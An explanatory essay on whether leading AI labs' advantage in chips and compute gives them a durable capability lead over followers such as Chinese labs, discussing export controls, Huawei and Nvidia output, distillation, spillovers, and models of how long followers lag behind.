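# Do leading AI labs hold a lasting capability lead, or can rivals catch up despite having fewer chips?

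## What is granted about chips, and what remains in dispute

Artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, run on specialised computer chips, and a handful of companies and governments decide who gets the best ones. US developers have far more of these chips than anyone else. They also have the most capable models, but their lead is only a matter of months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from a research group that tracks the industry, put the best freely downloadable models four months behind on average in early 2026. It is unclear whether the advantage in chips will lead to a lasting advantage in what the models can do. US restrictions on selling chips to China rest largely on the expectation that it will.

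### What compute is for

"Compute" means the computing power used for AI. Developers use it to train models, run experiments and answer users' questions. Training adjusts a model's billions of internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) as the model processes huge amounts of data. Experiments are smaller trials that show whether a new method works before a developer risks a full training run on it. Most of the labs' compute spending goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho. A lab that is short of chips therefore has to train smaller models, serve fewer customers and test fewer ideas.

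Demand for compute is growing fast. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which compiled data on more than 500 systems, found that the compute used to train the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. By 2025, the largest systems had over 100,000 chips and drew as much power as a medium-sized city.

### Where the chips come from

The supply chain for AI chips has several chokepoints, which are steps with so few suppliers that those suppliers, or their governments, can cut others off.

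Nvidia, an American company, is the leading designer, and Google and Amazon design chips of their own. Almost all the manufacturing happens at a single company in Taiwan, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* notes. That company is TSMC. A finished AI chip has two main parts: a logic die, which does the calculating, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it, which feed the die with data. A fast die with slow memory sits idle much of the time. Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, are major suppliers of HBM. Further back in the chain are the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. The most advanced kind uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only one company in the world, ASML of the Netherlands, makes it, as Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told the US Senate. (Tarun Chhabra is head of national security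 at Anthropic, which sells frontier models and campaigns for tight controls.)

China is weak in chip manufacturing, memory and lithography. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, has no EUV lithography machines, and its best mass-production process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, against 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next generation of chips, according to Epoch AI. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, has relied on foreign parts to compensate. When engineers took apart its top chip of 2025, they found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

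The United States has used these chokepoints against China in steps. During Donald Trump's first term, it pressed the Netherlands to keep EUV machines out of China. The first broad rule came on October 7, 2022 and covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. It barred sales of any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, a model from 2020. In December 2024 the bureau added HBM and more chipmaking equipment. Policy then loosened. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has over six times the processing power of the best chip Nvidia could sell there before. A month later the bureau changed how it reviews licences in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Nvidia has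 since stopped shipping H200s to China, and Beijing, which wants its firms to buy Chinese chips, has withheld approval for about 600,000 of them, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. The newest rule, of November 16, 2026, covers rented computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if that data centre will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of compute. TechCrunch put the threshold at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

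### How big the compute advantage is

The most frequently quoted estimates are that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. They come from McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that argues for keeping the export controls. McGuire multiplied the number of chips each company was likely to make by the processing performance of each chip. The 4% and 2% rest on the generous assumption that Huawei will make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. McGuire's middle assumptions halve those chip numbers, which puts Huawei's output at under 3% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2027. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, repeats the 4% and 2% as plain forecasts, although in the original they are closer to an upper limit.

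A year later, the estimate has held up rather well. In September 2026, Epoch AI projected that Huawei would make 1.5 million chips that year and Nvidia 5.9 million. That is about a quarter as many, and each Huawei chip has roughly a seventh of the processing power. Epoch AI converts both totals into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip that first shipped in 2022) with the same processing power. Huawei's output comes to 0.88 million H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million, which puts Huawei at a little under 4% of Nvidia's total, and at no more than 6% within the error range. Huawei made more chips in 2025 than McGuire's middle case allowed for, but its share stayed tiny because Nvidia's chips had improved so much.

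The near future looks worse for Huawei. Only about 240,000 of its 2026 chips carry Chinese-made HBM. The rest use slower memory, smuggled memory or foreign memory from a stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out this year. On domestic HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for some kinds of work, it could reach about 3% in 2028. These comparisons are on paper and leave out software, where Nvidia is also ahead.

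The figures above compare what two companies make in a year. The gap between the compute available to each country is smaller. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly seven to one, while Nvidia's output is about twenty-five times Huawei's. China has bought many foreign chips, legally and otherwise, and its firms also rent capacity abroad, which makes up about 30% of their supply by one analyst's estimate in The Straits Times. The 4% production figure therefore greatly understates China's share of the world's usable compute, though a seven-to-one US advantage is still very large. If the US blocks these purchases and rentals, the ratio of usable compute should move towards the production ratio.

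### Three claims in one

Arguments about AI chips tend to run three claims together:

1. Some companies and governments control the supply of advanced chips.
2. Therefore they, and the labs they favour, have more compute.
3. Therefore those labs have a lasting lead in capability.

Hardly anyone disputes who controls the chips, so that control is a safe starting point. Even the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, quotes the industry analyst Xiang Ligang, who says the most advanced lithography machines remain a bottleneck.

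Control over chips also translates, though imperfectly, into compute for the leading labs. These labs mostly do not own their chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent theirs, and five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI could track at the end of 2025. A country's compute is also spread over many users who are not building frontier models. Still, the leading labs' own share is very large. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. All of China had around two million, if Epoch AI is right that some 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents made up a third of its total.

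The main dispute is over whether more compute produces a lasting lead. If compute were all that mattered, a follower with a tenth of the leader's supply would take about 20 months to reach the leader's current level, at the 4.1-fold yearly growth reported in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Epoch AI measured a lag of four months for open models. The 20-month estimate is rough, since it assumes that both sides grow at the same pace and treats a lab's total compute as a stand-in for what it uses for one model. But the difference is too large to be a rounding error, so something besides compute accounts for a good part of the followers' progress.

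In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Ho considers three ways followers might make up for having fewer chips. They could invent more efficient methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, a practice called distillation. Each narrows the gap only if it helps labs with less compute more than labs with more, because a method that helps everyone equally leaves a tenfold gap unchanged. Ho thinks distillation does help labs with less compute more, and could make up for a several-fold shortage, but doubts that all three methods together could make up for a tenfold one.

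Anthropic goes further, arguing that more compute lets a lab run more experiments, that more experiments produce better algorithms, and that this advantage compounds into a durable lead. It says Chinese labs have kept close through distillation and by evading chip controls, and that governments could stop both. If so, today's short lag is a poor predictor of the future gap. Anthropic would gain commercially from weaker competitors, which is a reason to check its argument carefully but not to dismiss it. Those who disagree point out that the trailing labs have been short of chips for years and are still only months behind.

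### Who the followers are

The frontier is the highest capability that any released model has reached, and a follower is a developer whose best model falls short of it. The followers that get the most attention are Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). MiniMax and Zhipu together spent less than a tenth as much on compute in 2025 as Anthropic did, according to Epoch AI.

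The question also matters to open-weight developers, to smaller companies such as France's Mistral AI, and to states with no leading lab. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, while outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service or a licensed host. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in early 2025 and China had 15%, which left Britain, Germany and Japan with marginal shares. Such countries can rent a closed model from abroad or download an open one, so they have a direct interest in how far open models trail closed ones.

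Most of the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, but "Chinese models" and "open models" are different categories that people often conflate. A lab's home country is more or less fixed, while openness is a business decision that companies keep reversing. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg published an essay praising open AI in July 2024, but the American company has since backed away from that policy. Baidu went the other way and opened its ERNIE 4.5 model after DeepSeek's success. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has lately leaned towards keeping models closed. If the best Chinese labs all stopped releasing their weights, open models would fall further behind the frontier even though China's capabilities had not slipped.

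### Two ways to measure a lead

A lead can be measured as a lag, which is how long a follower takes to reach a level of capability after the frontier does, or as a score gap, which is the difference between their scores on the same date. The score gap can grow even while the lag stays the same. Suppose the frontier starts at 100 points on some test and gains one point a month in the first year, then two points a month in the second. A follower reaches every score six months after the frontier did. The lag stays at six months, but the score gap grows from six points at the end of the first year to 12 points six months later.

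| | Frontier | Follower | Lag | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 1 | 112 | 106 | 6 months | 6 points |
| End of year 2 | 136 | 124 | 6 months | 12 points |

A follower's score gap equals its lag in time multiplied by the frontier's average speed over that period. If the frontier's speed doubles and the lag stays the same, the score gap doubles. A follower that holds the score gap steady while the frontier speeds up is shortening its lag. Epoch AI found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Those figures imply that the frontier was moving at about two points a month.

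The right measure depends on the purpose. A government that wants time to prepare for a dangerous capability needs to know the lag. Two sides in a direct contest, such as attackers and defenders of computer networks, may care more about the score gap at the time. Both measures normally cover only released models, but labs sometimes hold back their best ones, so a leader's private lead can be longer than its public one. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

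The lag between the leading labs and their followers could grow, hold steady or shrink. It could grow as the leaders benefit from having more compute. Anthropic thinks the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it tightens chip controls and stops distillation. If the lag holds steady, followers will keep matching the leaders' capabilities the same few months later, even if the gap in scores changes. If it shrinks, followers will eventually catch up, or the difference will stop mattering for most uses.

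A lead is durable if it persists or grows when followers try to close it, rather than shrinking as they copy and invest. A four-month lag that followers couldn't close in a decade of trying would be durable, but it could still be too short for a policy that needs a year. It also matters whether the followers are trying. Ho points out that some Chinese labs may be aiming for cheap models more than for the most capable ones, and a lag that nobody is working to close is weak evidence that they couldn't close it.

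## The view that more compute becomes a lasting lead

Anthropic made the fullest case for a durable lead in its May 2026 paper on two scenarios for 2028. Its core claim is that an advantage in compute "compounds into algorithmic advantage", because labs need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. A better algorithm gets more out of each unit of compute, so a lab with more compute gains more from it. Anthropic therefore denies that followers can substitute clever methods for chips. It expects the compounding to speed up as AI models do more of the research.

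The two scenarios differ in what the US government does. In one, it stops chip smuggling, cuts off Chinese labs' access to foreign data centres, tightens controls on chipmaking equipment and curbs distillation. US models are then 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, with the lead still growing, and Chinese labs don't match a breakthrough released that year until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the government leaves these loopholes open and Chinese models stay a few months behind.

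Part of the reasoning goes back to January 2025, when DeepSeek alarmed investors with strong, cheaply trained models. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that labs find "compute multipliers" all the time. Most make training about 1.2 times as efficient, some make it twice as efficient, and occasionally one makes it ten times as efficient. He argued that labs put the savings into training smarter models, and spend as much as before or more, because smarter models are worth so much to them. On this account, a cheap Chinese model doesn't show that chips matter less, since the leaders will apply the same technique with far bigger budgets.

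That would keep the leaders ahead, but it wouldn't make their lead grow. For that, compute has to bring other advantages with it.

### More compute, more experiments

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of a lab's research compute goes into the final training runs that produce released models. It compares OpenAI with Z.ai and MiniMax, which disclosed their research compute in stock-market filings.

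| | Research compute | Share for final training runs | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $189 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $109 million |

"Everything else" means experiments, generating training data, and training models that the lab never releases. OpenAI spent about 24 times as much on it as Z.ai and 41 times as much as MiniMax. It spent only 15 to 18 times as much as they did on final training runs, so comparing the training costs of finished models understates how much more exploring the leader can do. The claim that DeepSeek did for $6 million what cost American labs billions is misleading for the same reason, since the $6 million paid for one training run. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 advanced Nvidia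 chips, which Amodei valued at about $1 billion.

A follower may not need to explore as much, however, because it can watch the leaders and skip whatever failed. If followers do this, they should spend a larger share of their compute on final runs than leaders do. MiniMax's share is larger than OpenAI's, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's drops to about 12% without its Hailuo video models. Denain and Wu think that data from three companies, with wide error bars, can't settle whether followers explore less, which seems right.

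A more serious objection is that good ideas may not take much compute to find. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) listed 36 innovations used in two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute behind the original research on each. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and about half would have been possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Barnett concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of better algorithms in rival countries.

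These estimates are low, as Barnett acknowledges. They count the experiments in the published papers but not the failures that came before. They often leave out the compute-heavy test of whether an idea still works in a large model, and they exclude methods that closed labs keep secret. The requirements are also rising, by about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute. Barnett projects that the typical innovation will take around 1,000 H100s by 2028.

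Even so, a follower can afford 1,000 chips. At the rental prices that Denain and Wu assume ($1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour), Z.ai's $189 million would have paid for between 7,000 and 14,000 chips running all year. So the leaders' extra compute mostly lets them run more experiments, and few experiments are too large for a well-funded follower. More experiments should produce more discoveries, but probably not in proportion, since any sensible lab tries its most promising ideas first. The evidence supports a weaker version of this part of Anthropic's argument.

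### Methods that reward scale

Some improvements help a large lab more than a small one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* while trying to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They replaced modern components in small models with older ones and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. With other researchers' measurements included, the total reduction was still below a factor of 100.

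Gundlach and colleagues found the missing gains when they varied the size of the models. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the gap is about 350-fold. Chinchilla, a 2022 recipe for balancing a model's size against the amount of training data, also helps more at larger scale and adds a factor of 3.7. Together, the two improvements account for 88% of the progress the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, and everything else adds a factor of 2.6.

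Methods like these make a compute lead more valuable. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63% each time compute rises 4.1-fold. On that trend, a lab with ten times the compute gets a bit more than twice the advantage, so a tenfold lead now has the effect that a lead of more than twentyfold would have had with LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues add that such methods can look unimpressive in small tests, so a lab with little compute might discard the next one without realising its value.

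History supports that worry less than one might expect. By Barnett's account, the Google team that introduced the Transformer in 2017 trained all its models on a single machine with eight chips. The benefit of the most scale-dependent improvement on record was therefore visible at a scale almost any lab could afford. Google also published the Transformer, as it did Chinchilla, and other labs have used both for years. Both increase the gain from each extra chip, but neither gave its inventors a lasting monopoly.

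The measurements have limits as well. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of at most 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and extrapolated far beyond them. Their study stops in 2023 and, like Barnett's, covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Labs have since moved most of their effort elsewhere. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training took 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and will take 7% by late 2026. Post-training, which includes teaching models to reason through trial and error, has gone from 5% to 55%. Much now depends on whether the newer methods benefit from scale in the same way, which neither study can show.

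### Where researchers go

Compute also helps labs recruit. Qian reports that Chinese labs struggle to attract researchers from the United States partly because the shortage of chips would give those researchers less freedom to try new ideas. Chinese labs also pay less. According to Anson Ho of Epoch AI, junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Qian reports a much larger gap, with Chinese pay at roughly an eighth of the American level. The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless the gap is far larger for senior staff, but either way American labs can outbid their rivals.

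Most researchers who move to the United States stay there. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, according to research that Qian cites. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic.

But the retention figure covers only people who had already left China, so it misses everyone who trained there and never moved. DeepSeek is the standard example of what such people can do. Among those who returned, Yang Zhilin runs Moonshot and Yao Shunyu is chief AI scientist at Tencent. And if DeepSeek could build near-frontier models with a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, headcount can't matter that much. The American advantage also depends partly on researchers of Chinese origin, who made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. It would suffer if immigration policy drove them away, though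 Qian doubts that any such loss would be big enough to affect the frontier soon.

### Revenue and the next round of chips

Better models bring in customers, whose money pays for more chips. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Z.ai earned about $105 million in all of 2025.

That comparison is rather unfair to Z.ai, because both companies were growing very fast and the periods don't match. Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai'nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı* reported that Z.ai's annual recurring revenue (current subscription and usage income, scaled up to a year) had reached $1.6 billion by the end of August 2026. According to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows*, Anthropic's equivalent figure had passed $65 billion a month earlier, about 40 times as much. Z.ai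 is also just one company. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives what is probably the best single measure of the difference in earning power, putting the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue.

The leaders spend a large part of their money on compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in that same quarter, and its spending is growing fourfold a year. It can also spend money it has yet to earn. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, it announced a $50 billion construction programme. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt that investors have since committed to it. Broadcom and Google, which profit when Anthropic uses more of Google's chips, agreed to absorb part of the losses if the payments stop. Lenders charged 5.75% interest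 on the largest portion that Broadcom backs, and 8.5% on a riskier portion without that backing.

Followers can raise money too. Z.ai's market value briefly passed HK$1 trillion in June 2026, before falling by about half. But export controls make it hard for followers to turn that money into the best chips. Z.ai has said that limited computing resources are holding back its growth and that shortages at busy times have hurt its service. Chokepoints probably help the leaders most here, because they stop a popular follower from growing the way Anthropic did.

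The leading labs could still run short of money. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, almost all of it on compute, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. That is nearly seven times its cash and short-term investments, and about $70 billion is due within a year. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expects any return to profit to be brief.

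The loss isn't very alarming, because it is small beside the revenue and partly due to a $2 billion non-cash charge and the high price of $5 billion in short-term computing capacity, which Anthropic bought because it had more demand than it could serve. The commitments are the bigger risk. Next year's $70 billion is about what Anthropic now takes in annually, so the remaining $825 billion makes sense only if revenue keeps climbing steeply. If cheaper rivals took enough customers away, Anthropic would have less revenue, buy fewer new chips and see its lead shrink. There is also a physical limit. Epoch AI argues that the leading labs' compute can keep growing at recent rates only if the world builds data centres considerably faster, and spending on them is already close to $1 trillion a year.

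### Whether scarcity makes labs inventive

The usual reply to this argument is that a shortage of chips forces labs to be clever. Fortune (2026) called the Chinese industry "leaner by necessity". Ho suggests that this might happen because a lab with little compute has good reason to try a risky method that could save a lot of it. A lab whose training runs cost many times more also loses many times more when such a method fails, so it may stick to methods it knows.

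DeepSeek is the usual example of a lab catching up with fewer chips. Its V3 model, from December 2024, managed the stored record of earlier text more efficiently and extended the "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the model is active at a time. Amodei called these innovations genuine and impressive but denied that scarcity had caused them. DeepSeek's reported stock of chips was within a factor of two or three of the big American labs' stocks, so it wasn't especially short of them. Its model came close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older, at a cost Amodei considered normal given how quickly training was getting cheaper everywhere.

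If Amodei is right, DeepSeek was not yet very short of compute in 2024, so its results from that time are weak evidence of how scarcity affects a lab and can't show that it holds followers back. The period since then is a better test. Anthropic's position in 2026 is that Chinese labs are innovating, but not enough to make up for their lack of compute. Ho points out that the biggest advances, including the Transformer and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI, which have plenty of chips. And when a follower publishes a good method, as DeepSeek did, the leaders can use it too.

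### What the view predicts

If the view is correct, Chinese models should fall further behind American ones as the gap in compute widens. The lag should reach at least 12 months by 2028 if governments close the loopholes that Anthropic lists. If the lag stays at a few months despite the widening gap, that would count against the view.

As long as smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation continue, Anthropic can blame them if Chinese labs lag only slightly. A fair test of its view is therefore what happens after each one stops. The US rule of November 2026 on rented computing power could provide such a test. If Chinese labs rely on rented American chips as heavily as Anthropic says, and the rule is enforced, their models should fall noticeably further behind over the next year or two.

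Compute should also help explain which American lab is ahead, but the evidence for this is mixed. Anthropic was "almost certainly well behind OpenAI in compute in 2025", according to Epoch AI. Yet in July 2026, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) compared a new Chinese model with both Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to judge how good it was. A defender of the view could answer that both labs have far more compute than any follower, and that skill decides the order among labs with that much compute. That is plausible, but it would still mean that a lab can overcome a substantial gap in compute.

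Some of Amodei's forecasts can now be tested. In January 2025 he wrote that several companies could make good reasoning models only because the technique was new and still cheap, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true". Soon afterwards he told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's ability to keep producing near-frontier models would depend on how many chips it could get. In May 2026 he estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Axios reported, Moonshot released a model that rivalled Fable and GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks.

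The forecast about reasoning models looks wrong so far, unless distillation explains the followers' success. The cyber estimate is harder to judge, because general benchmarks don't measure hacking. Z.ai said in August that its GLM-5.3 model matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on some tests of finding software flaws but did worse at the more complex work of exploiting them. Exploitation is arguably the more dangerous skill, so Amodei's estimate may still prove correct.

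## The view that followers stay a few months behind

Other writers accept that compute keeps the leaders in front but doubt that the lead will grow much. They expect each new capability to reach followers within months, by which time the leaders will have moved on. Lambert (2026) gave this position its name in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*. Nathan Lambert, who was then building open models at the research institute Ai2 and campaigns for them, still thought claims that they were closing in on the frontier were overblown. The gap was holding steady at about six months, and Lambert thought a future gap of six to nine months was by far the most likely outcome. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in April 2026, similarly concluded that labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't compete at the frontier but can use several shortcuts to stay fairly close.

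### Which shortcuts narrow the gap

Ho judges a shortcut by whether it helps labs with little compute more than labs with a lot. Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and a follower has 10. If both adopt a method that triples what they get from each chip, they have the equivalent of 300 and 30 units, and the gap is still tenfold. If only the follower can use the method, the gap falls to about threefold. If the leader keeps it secret, the gap grows to thirtyfold.

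In Ho's view, inventing better methods doesn't help followers more than leaders, because labs with more compute are at least as good at it. Distillation does, since a lab that already has the strongest model has no better one to learn from. Spillovers, ideas that pass from one developer to another, are harder to judge because they clearly help followers but may help leaders nearly as much.

### Two breakthroughs that spread

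One of Ho's examples is AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It amazed biologists in late 2020, and within seven months a small academic team had built something close to it, called RoseTTAFold. The team knew AlphaFold 2's broad design, including that one trained system went from protein sequences to a finished shape, but not its exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. DeepMind published those details on July 15, 2021, the day RoseTTAFold came out.

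RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2 and scored 80.3% on a standard accuracy test, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%. A rough description was therefore enough for outsiders to get close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy, but not to match it. AlphaFold 2 was also fairly easy for a university to imitate, because it took less than a thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek's R1.

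R1 is the better-known case. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Ho cites an estimate that R1 took a tenth of o1's training compute, though the o1 figure is largely a guess. On that estimate, DeepSeek appears to have made up for the whole tenfold shortage.

But R1 wasn't quite as good as o1. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran the main models of each period on benchmarks from that time. R1 started 12 points behind. An updated version closed that gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after the o1 preview, but by then OpenAI and Google had better reasoning models. The true delay was longer, because OpenAI must have had o1 working for some time before announcing it.

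Ho mentions a possible "four-minute mile" effect, in which one lab's success convinces others that something is possible and worth the effort. This would help labs with plenty of chips as well as those short of them. Ho heard second-hand that Anthropic, another leading lab, reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method about two weeks after the announcement, which would make it the fastest lab known to have done so.

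### Why copying takes time and leaders do it too

A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still have to train a model with it. Ho assumes this takes about three months, during which the leader keeps improving. In practice, the follower also has to work out which details matter. That seems to take a lot of compute, since Z.ai and MiniMax both used far more on experiments than on final training runs.

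Leaders also read what the followers publish. In late 2024, academic researchers introduced Gated Delta Networks, a way for models to handle long texts with less computation. By mid-2026, according to Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, Moonshot had built a related design into its flagship model, Kimi K3, and Alibaba and Nvidia had adopted similar ones. About a year and a half passed between the paper and the idea's use in a model of that size, and any leading lab could have used it in the meantime.

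People also carry ideas in both directions. Researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral, but many more academics have gone to labs with plenty of compute. Most of those labs are in the San Francisco Bay Area, where, according to Lambert, staff chat with friends after work about their employers' latest technical secrets. Chinese labs build openly on one another's work, which Lambert thinks helps good methods spread faster there.

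Ho also cites an estimate from economics that a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. Market value is a poor measure of model quality, as Ho largely acknowledges. Still, nothing in this evidence suggests that spillovers alone could make up for having a tenth of the compute.

### Cheaper for everyone, but the biggest spender gets further

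Followers would trail the leader even if copying were instant and free. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, which separates two effects of better chips and methods. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance gets cheaper. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is that a given budget buys better performance. Both effects benefit everyone, so when a smaller developer can afford to train a model as good as the previous best, the biggest spender can use the same improvements to train a better one.

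A rough calculation shows how this produces a steady lag. Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and a follower has 10, and both stocks grow 4.1-fold a year, the rate *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports for training compute. Suppose also that both labs always use the same methods, and that better methods and data cut the compute needed for any given capability tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess (with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold). Multiplying the two rates gives 41-fold yearly growth in "effective compute", which is compute adjusted for how well a lab uses it. That is tenfold growth every 7.4 months, so the follower, with a tenth of the leader's compute, stays about 7.4 months behind.

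| Months from start | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 7.4 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 14.9 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 22.3 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

The follower reaches each capability level 7.4 months after the leader. Over the first 7.4 months, better methods reduce the compute needed to match the leader's original model from 100 units to 24, a change called the access effect. The follower's stock grows from 10 units to 24 in that time, just enough to match that model. The leader's stock grows to 240 units, which the same methods make equivalent to 1,000 units used with the original methods, a gain called the performance effect.

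These shared improvements fail Ho's test, because the leader still has ten times as much effective compute at every date. But they shorten the lag, because a tenfold disadvantage takes fewer months to make up when everyone improves quickly. This probably explains much of why Epoch AI measured a lag of four months, rather than the 20 months that growth in chips alone would imply.

The result depends heavily on how fast methods improve. The lag would be 13 months if they improve twofold a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, and five months if they improve fiftyfold. MIRI, a research institute that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, gives a central estimate of twentyfold in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. At that rate, the lag would be about six months.

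The example also leaves out delays in learning new methods and gains from distillation. If each new method reached the follower three months late, the lag would grow from 7.4 months to about nine. If distillation then tripled the follower's effective compute, the lag would fall to just under six months. That is close to the observed lag, but the inputs are so uncertain that the match could easily be luck.

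### How followers keep catching up

Lambert had expected the gap to widen because the leading American labs can spend much more on research, data and chips. One explanation Lambert offers is that performance rises with the logarithm of compute. In the table, each tenfold increase in compute would then add roughly the same amount of performance, so a leader with ten times the compute would be only one step ahead.

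It is also cheaper to go second. Labs now do much of their training in "environments", which are simulated tasks that a model practises until it succeeds. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, reports that the leading US labs pay enormous sums for new environments and that followers, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. A Moonshot engineer made a similar point after the release of Kimi K3, as Lambert and Brand, in *Open models recap*, recount: it helps that the lab is only trying to catch up, not to push the frontier. (Lambert's co-host, Florian Brand, works at Prime Intellect, a company that helps customers adapt open models.)

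This advantage passes Ho's test, but it shrinks as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to copy. The economist Li Gan built that into a simple model of a leader and a follower. In the model of Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower's speed has two parts:

follower's speed = progress from its own research + (share of the gap that copying closes each month × the gap)

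Suppose the leader gains two points a month, while the follower gains 0.4 points from its own research plus a tenth of the gap between them from copying. When the gap is 16 points, the follower gains 0.4 + 1.6 = 2 points a month and stays eight months behind. If the gap shrinks to 10 points, the follower gains only 1.4 points a month, so the gap widens. If the gap grows to 24 points, the follower gains 2.8 points a month and recovers some ground. If it ever drew level, it would gain only the 0.4 points from its own research and fall behind again.

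A lag like this tends to return to the same size after it grows or shrinks, so it could last for years without anyone intending it. In Gan's version, copying closes about 11% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. But Gan chose the inputs to fit a scenario, so they aren't evidence of how much real followers copy.

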